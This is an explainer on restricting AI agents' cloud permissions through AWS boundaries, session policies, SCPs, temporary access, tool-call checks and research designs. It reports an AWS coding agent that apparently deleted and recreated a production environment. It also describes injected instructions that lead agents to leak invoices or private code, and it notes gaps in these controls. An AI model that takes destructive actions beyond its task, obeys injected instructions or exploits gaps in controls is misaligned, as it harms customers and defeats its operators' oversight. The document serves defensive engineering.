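When a company decides which extra permissions a boundary should allow, it should look for any that would let the agent do an existing job more broadly. The billing agent corrects one record at a time with `dynamodb:UpdateItem`. Adding `dynamodb:BatchWriteItem` to the boundary would also allow it to replace or delete many records at once. An unrelated permission, such as reading a public price list, doesn't add another way to change records.

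A permissions boundary can't allow one tool and block another if both use the same permission. If one tool corrects a single record and another applies a spreadsheet of corrections to the whole table, both may need only `dynamodb:UpdateItem`. The company has to restrict the second tool in the tool's code, or not give it to the agent.

A tight boundary also causes failures. The errors in the studies were temporary, whereas an IAM denial lasts until somebody changes a policy, and neither study tested how models react to such a denial. If models react to it as they did to the temporary errors, the most dangerous boundary is one that blocks a narrow action but allows a broader action with the same effect, because the agent would respond to the denial by taking the broader action.

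### The AWS interruption of December 2025

An incident at AWS shows how hard it can be to tell whether a boundary would have helped. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report from February 2026, in which four people familiar with the matter said a system used by AWS customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the report, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

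Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. In its public reply, it said the problem came from a misconfigured role and could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it called an access-control issue, not an AI autonomy issue. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user changes that setting. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon still attributed the outage to user error.

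The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both sides could be largely right about the December incident. An engineer's role may have had too many permissions, and an agent may have used them to delete something that a person would have left alone. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same change, but that doesn't show that one would have. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to play down the tool's part, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

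The Decoder finds Amazon's explanation hard to reconcile with the safeguards the company added afterwards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Those safeguards are weak evidence against the explanation, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

Amazon's version is actually the more favourable one for boundaries. If the permissions were broader than expected, somebody had a narrower set in mind, and a boundary could have enforced it. If AWS deliberately gave Kiro everything its operator could do, a boundary written to match that decision would have allowed the deletion. Several facts would settle the question:

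| Fact to establish | A boundary could have prevented the deletion if | A boundary would probably not have helped if |
|---|---|---|
| Whose role Kiro used | Kiro had its own role | Kiro used the engineer's role, and the engineer needed to delete environments |
| How the role was misconfigured | Someone had added too much to its permissions policies | Someone had run Kiro under the wrong role, and that role was meant to be powerful |
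| What Kiro's task required | The task didn't involve deleting resources | Replacing environments was part of its normal work |
| What carried out the deletion | Kiro's role made the requests itself | Kiro started another service that used its own role |
| Whether the role already had a boundary | It had none, or one that was looser than intended | It had the intended boundary, and that allowed the deletion |

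Neither account provides these facts. The internal review that The Decoder mentions may well contain them.

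## Other limits to combine with a boundary

A permissions boundary stays the same whether the billing agent is answering a question about one invoice or following an injected instruction to read 400. Some other limits can differ between these cases. A company can also restrict a whole account or a single session, operation or tool call.

| Limit | Applies to | Changes | Who maintains it | Failure it addresses |
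|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service control policy (SCP) | Every identity in an account | Rarely | The organisation's cloud administrators | Somebody forgot to restrict a role |
| Permissions boundary | One role | When the agent's job changes | The security team | Engineers granted the role too much |
| Session policy | One session | With every task | The engineers who write the program that starts sessions | The agent uses one customer's session to reach another customer's data |
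| Temporary elevation | One operation | With every request | The owner of the approval process | A powerful permission is available when no task needs it |
| Tool-call policy | Each call to a tool | When business rules change | The team responsible for the tool | The agent takes a permitted action with the wrong details |

### How AWS divides the work

AWS divides the work according to the identities involved when an agent makes a call. The agent has its own identity in the company's directory and runs under a role. Each call also has a context, such as the session's credentials, and may carry the identity of a user the agent is acting for.

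Under this scheme, broad limits belong on the role and its boundary. Limits on a single operation belong in the session policy, in session tags (labels that software attaches to a session) and in policy conditions. Limits that depend on the user belong with the user's identity, and the resource checks them. Service control policies (SCPs) block actions that no agent in the organisation should ever take.

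AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, so that stolen credentials soon stop working. It also suggests conditions on a request's region, time and source network. A network condition can make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's computer, but it doesn't help against prompt injection, because the agent itself makes the harmful request from the company's own network.

An SCP can't be very specific, since it has to suit every identity in the account. But it covers roles that have no boundary, and it limits grants that name a session, which an implicit deny in a boundary doesn't limit. SCPs don't restrict an organisation's management account, so agents shouldn't run there.

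### A permission that expires by itself

A time condition can enforce the expiry date of a short trial. Suppose the billing company wants to let the agent list the invoice bucket until the end of March. The owner adds this statement to the boundary:

```
{
  "Sid": "ListingTrial",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2027-04-01T00:00:00Z" }
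  }
}
```

From 1 April the condition no longer matches, so the boundary stops allowing the action without anyone editing it. The date works better in the boundary than in a permissions policy because the billing agent's role also has `s3:*`, and an expiry date on one grant would have no effect while the other remained.

### A session for one customer

A session policy can use facts that nobody knows until a task begins, such as which customer has written. The program that receives customers' messages assumes the billing agent's role and passes a policy like this one (again invented):

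```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/48213/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:GetItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-central-1:111122223333:table/example-customers",
      "Condition": {
        "ForAllValues:StringEquals": { "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["48213"] }
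      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ses:SendEmail",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ses:eu-central-1:111122223333:identity/example.com",
      "Condition": {
        "ForAllValues:StringEquals": { "ses:Recipients": ["customer@example.net"] }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

During this session the agent can read the invoices and record of customer 48213 and send email only to her address. The example assumes that each customer's invoices are in a separate folder and that the customer number is the table's main key. The boundary still applies, so the email must also come from the billing address.

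This policy would have prevented the disclosure of 400 invoices described in the previous section. The injected instruction could still reach the model, but IAM would block the agent from reading other customers' invoices or writing to an outsider.

The protection a session policy gives depends on the program that starts the session. That program should take the customer number from the customer's login, because an attacker can put any number in an email. It should also choose the policy before the model reads the email, and keep its own credentials away from the agent. If the agent could start new sessions itself, an injected instruction might make it start one with no session policy.

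A narrow session also blocks some legitimate work. A customer with a personal account and a business account might ask about both, but the agent could open only one, so the program would have to start another session.

### Temporary access for a refund

The session policy above leaves out `lambda:InvokeFunction`, so the agent can't pay a refund by default. For such cases AWS suggests just-in-time access, which grants a permission for one operation and then withdraws it. A company can build this with IAM Identity Center (AWS's sign-in service) or its own approval program on Lambda.

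At the billing company, the refund tool sends an access request to an approval program, which checks the payment records for a duplicate payment. If the program finds one, it starts a second session under the agent's role, with a session policy that allows only the refund function.

This works because the boundary already allows the refund function. The role's own policies can't give a session permissions beyond the boundary, so temporarily granting `dynamodb:DeleteItem` would require either changing the boundary or using a separate role with its own boundary. A separate role is usually better because the agent's ordinary sessions never get the permission.

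Temporary access can still last long enough to do damage. AWS sessions for software that assumes a role last at least 15 minutes, and an agent caught in the refund loop described earlier could pay out $180,000 in that time. To prevent this, the approval program could call the refund function once itself and never give the agent the credentials.

### Checks on each tool call

Software between the model and its tools can check the amount of a refund, which IAM doesn't do. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced one such product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which works outside the agent's code to block unauthorised actions.

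The billing company's tool-call policy might allow a refund only if the invoice belongs to the customer in the current session and the amount is no more than the invoice total. The software should get that total from the company's records, because the model may have misread it or taken a false figure from the customer's email.

Progent, a research system from 2025, applies programmable policies to an agent's actions as they happen. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's policy automatically but needs approval to expand it. An injected instruction therefore can't expand the policy unless somebody approves the change. But writing the policies takes work. Luo, Shen and colleagues had to write policy templates for every class of task when they compared Progent with their own method in *PRISM* (2026).

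Permissions are harder to check when one agent passes work to another. AWS warns on its security blog that an agent in such a chain can do more than the original user authorised. It recommends writing the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies.

### One refund under all five limits

Suppose customer 48213 writes that she paid twice in March and wants $40 back. The company has the seven-action boundary, the other limits described above, and an SCP that blocks every region except Frankfurt. Its tool-call policy covers only refunds.

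The agent starts its session and reads the customer's record and her two March invoices. It then calls the refund tool. The tool-call policy accepts the $40 amount, and the approval program finds the duplicate payment and allows the refund. The agent then emails the customer about the refund. Each request passes every limit that applies to it.

The table shows what would happen if the agent tried something else during the same conversation.

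| Attempt | Limits that stop it |
|---|---|
| Start a server in another region | SCP, boundary and session policy |
| Delete one of the two invoices | Boundary and session policy |
| Read another customer's invoice | Session policy |
| Email the invoices to an outsider | Session policy |
| Refund $4,000 | Tool-call policy |
| Refund an invoice that the customer paid only once | Approval program for temporary access |
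| Refund the same $40 again | None, unless the approval program or the refund function keeps a record of earlier refunds |

The SCP and the boundary are redundant in this conversation as long as the session policy is correct. They matter if the program that starts sessions has a bug and passes no policy, or if an engineer runs the agent some other way.

### Elastic least privilege

A session policy suits a task whose needs are clear at the start. But a coding assistant may discover halfway through that it has to change a file it had only meant to read. For such agents, Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with few permissions and borrows more as it needs them, and each loan uses up part of a budget. So far this is only a design for further research.

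A program called the issuer decides on each request and supplies short-lived credentials. It works with three limits:

- The **baseline** is the set of permissions the agent always has, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the most it can have unless its owner changes the policy.
- The **ceiling** is a set of rules from the organisation's security team that forbid certain operations and combinations outright.

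One of the ceiling's rules forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The issuer keeps a record of which of these a session has had, even after the agent gives up the permission, because the data may still be in the model's context.

Parkinson and colleagues compare the ceiling to a permissions boundary, but the envelope seems a closer match because, like a boundary, it is a fixed set of permissions. The ceiling also depends on what the session has already done, which IAM doesn't track.

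A **lease** gives the agent an extra permission for a limited time. A permission's power, w, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The longest lease in the example is 60 minutes divided by w, so the agent can read for an hour but write for only 20 minutes. It can return a permission early to save money in its budget. The issuer takes the permission back when the lease ends or the budget runs out.

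**Cost.** For n borrowed permissions, the cost per minute is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ).

The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, then s = 1 / (1 − φ). With one of the three properties above, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer always refuses to grant the third. Since s multiplies the whole sum, a step towards a forbidden combination also raises the cost of everything the agent has already borrowed.

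The factor h makes repeated requests more expensive. If the agent made earlier requests a₁, a₂, … minutes ago, then

h = 1 + λ(2^(−a₁/T) + 2^(−a₂/T) + …).

In the example, λ is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes, so a request made a moment ago adds 25% to the cost of the next one, and a request made half an hour ago adds 12.5%. Refused requests also count.

**Budget.** In this example, the budget refills at 5 units a minute, up to a maximum of 600. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget could cover the new cost per minute for ten minutes. Otherwise it asks the owner, who can approve extra credit for that request alone. The model receives the cost of each option before it chooses a tool.

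Over time, the issuer's records show which permissions the agent keeps borrowing and which baseline permissions it never uses. The owner then decides whether to change the baseline.

### The worked example

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a coding assistant whose user can access 50 repositories, 48 of them private. They ran a short simulation with settings they chose to make the design's behaviour visible, so the results aren't evidence that it works in practice.

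In one task, the assistant has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It borrows read access at 1.5 units a minute and finds the fault after six minutes. It then borrows write access as well, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and returns both permissions six minutes later.

| Plan | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6 minutes | 93 |
| Read and write for 12 minutes | 144 |
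| Read and write for 20 minutes | 240 |

The first and last rows come from the paper. The middle row is calculated from the paper's price of 12 units a minute for both permissions together. It shows that most of the saving comes from returning the permissions early, which is a simpler habit to teach an agent than planning which permissions to request first.

Another task simulates the attack mentioned earlier, in which an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. From minute 92, the agent borrows read access to one private repository a minute. Its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories after holding it for between 11 and 18 minutes each.

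The agent also tries twice to publish the code through a pull request (a proposed change) to a public repository, and the ceiling blocks both attempts. By the second attempt, the agent has lost access to the private repositories, but the issuer still treats the session as containing private data.

The ceiling therefore prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much the agent could read. An agent can copy a repository in seconds, so a budget alone offers little protection against disclosure. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the ceiling, or approval for each use, where misuse would be irreversible.

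### What the design guarantees

The design guarantees that no session breaks the ceiling and that borrowed permissions always expire. It also limits how much an agent can borrow over time, since power multiplied by minutes can't exceed the starting budget plus whatever the issuer and the owner add later. In the example, that limit could reach 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 in an hour, enough to read 15 private repositories for the whole hour. The rising rates charged against the budget keep the simulated agent well below this limit, but the limit itself is fairly loose.

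All of this holds whatever the model does, but only under four assumptions:

- Every route by which the agent can reach a resource passes through the issuer.
- The baseline itself obeys the ceiling.
- Someone has correctly labelled which permissions involve untrusted input, sensitive data or an outside channel.
- Credentials expire with their lease, and the issuer can cancel them quickly.

Parkinson and colleagues call the first assumption the most demanding. If a tool has its own long-lived token for a database, the agent can use access that the issuer never counted. The billing company's refund function raises the same problem, because it acts through a separate role.

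The ceiling would also stop the billing agent from doing its ordinary work, because every reply to a customer involves the forbidden combination. The company would need an exception, or a trusted program that checks each reply and sends it in a separate session.

### Fixed limits or limits that change with the task

Parkinson and colleagues favour limits that change with the task, since a fixed set of permissions that covers all of an agent's tasks is too large for any one of them. The single-customer session shows how much narrower a limit can be when it is set for a known task.

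Working out what a task needs is difficult. Luo and colleagues tried to do it by running agents in a resettable test environment, removing tools and checking whether the agents could still finish. They defined a tool's necessity as the chance of success with it minus the chance without it. They used these runs to train a model to predict which tools a task needs, and grouped similar tasks so that each group had its own set of tools. A second model assigns a new task to a group from its description alone.

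Across 325 tasks and 160 tools, the method removed 78.3% of the tools from the average set. The share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach by taking over one tool fell from 100% to 15.9%. The agents completed 78.2% of the tasks, and the failures were not necessarily due to missing tools. The tests used language models from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

In 6.8% of sessions, the method could not confidently assign the task to one group. It then gave the agent only the tools shared by the two most likely groups and required the user's approval for the rest. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day without supervision would have 68 sessions with nobody there to respond to the approval request.

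A limit that changes can also give an attacker something new to exploit. Under elastic least privilege, an attacker could use an injected instruction to waste the agent's budget and block legitimate work, or to learn from the prices which resources are sensitive. Fixed limits are easier to test because the company knows in advance what they allow. With a changing limit, it also has to test the program that makes the changes.

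It makes sense to put a changing limit, such as a session policy, inside a fixed one, such as a permissions boundary. A faulty session policy may be so tight that a task fails, or too loose, but even then the agent gets no more than its role and boundary allow. Luo and colleagues similarly regard choosing tools before a session and checking each action during it as measures that a company can combine.

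The billing company can identify the customer from her login, so it doesn't need a model to predict the task. A session policy inside the boundary is enough for most of its work. Prediction or borrowing makes more sense for a coding assistant, because the permissions it needs often become clear only as it works.

### What AWS announced in December 2026

AWS announced two relevant products at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. The first is IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explains that agents can use this identity instead of, for example, an employee's permissions.

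Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview of these identities, which distinguish agents that share a role. AWS assigns each identity using evidence from the service that runs the agent. Companies can refer to the identities in access policies and check the activity log to see what each agent did.

Agents can also prove their identity to outside services with a signed token or a certificate. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that tokens last up to an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, but administrators can shorten that to one hour. The preview is free in AWS's commercial regions.

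Giving an agent its own identity doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do. If the billing agent and the reminder agent share a role, the log could now show which of them changed a record, but under IAM's ordinary rules they would still share the role's boundary. A condition in the boundary might be able to check the new identity and set a different limit for each agent. Neither Biometric Update nor 林 mentions boundaries, so separate roles remain the safer choice, and a company should try such a condition in a test account before relying on it.

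The second product, Greenlight, checks each tool call against a company's rules. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) says Greenlight is in preview and blocks all tools and network destinations unless the company allows them. A language model drafts rules from material such as procedures and records of past calls. Before accepting a rule, the company can see which of those calls the rule would have blocked. AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, then enforces the rules from outside the agent.

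Greenlight also analyses the rules with automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what they permit without testing every case. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that it looks for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. This would address a weakness of boundaries, which do not check for such combinations. No one has published an independent test of how well Greenlight does this.

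Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports AWS's claim that a rule needs testing only once, because a proof covers every situation. But a proof shows only what follows from the rule as written. If the billing company's rule allows refunds up to $4,000 when somebody meant $400, Greenlight could prove that no refund exceeds $4,000, and the rule would still be wrong. A person has to check that the drafted rules match what the company intended.

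Greenlight also can't check a call that doesn't pass through the gateway or the sandbox. IAM would still check any AWS request that such a call made, so a company that adopts Greenlight should keep its permissions boundaries. Help Net Security's account of Greenlight doesn't mention them.

### Similar limits at Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud's nearest equivalent is the principal access boundary policy. Like an AWS boundary, it grants nothing and limits what other grants allow. However, it limits which whole projects, folders or organisations an identity can reach, not which actions the identity can take there. It also applies to a set of identities instead of a single role. The billing company could use one to confine its agent to a billing project, but the agent could still delete files there if its other permissions allowed it. To forbid deletion, the company would need a separate deny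 policy.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a special type of identity for agents and blocks these identities from holding certain powerful directory roles and permissions. Microsoft chooses what to block, so customers don't have to remember to set up the protection. But customers can't tailor the blocklist to one agent's job, the way the billing company tailored its limit with its seven actions.
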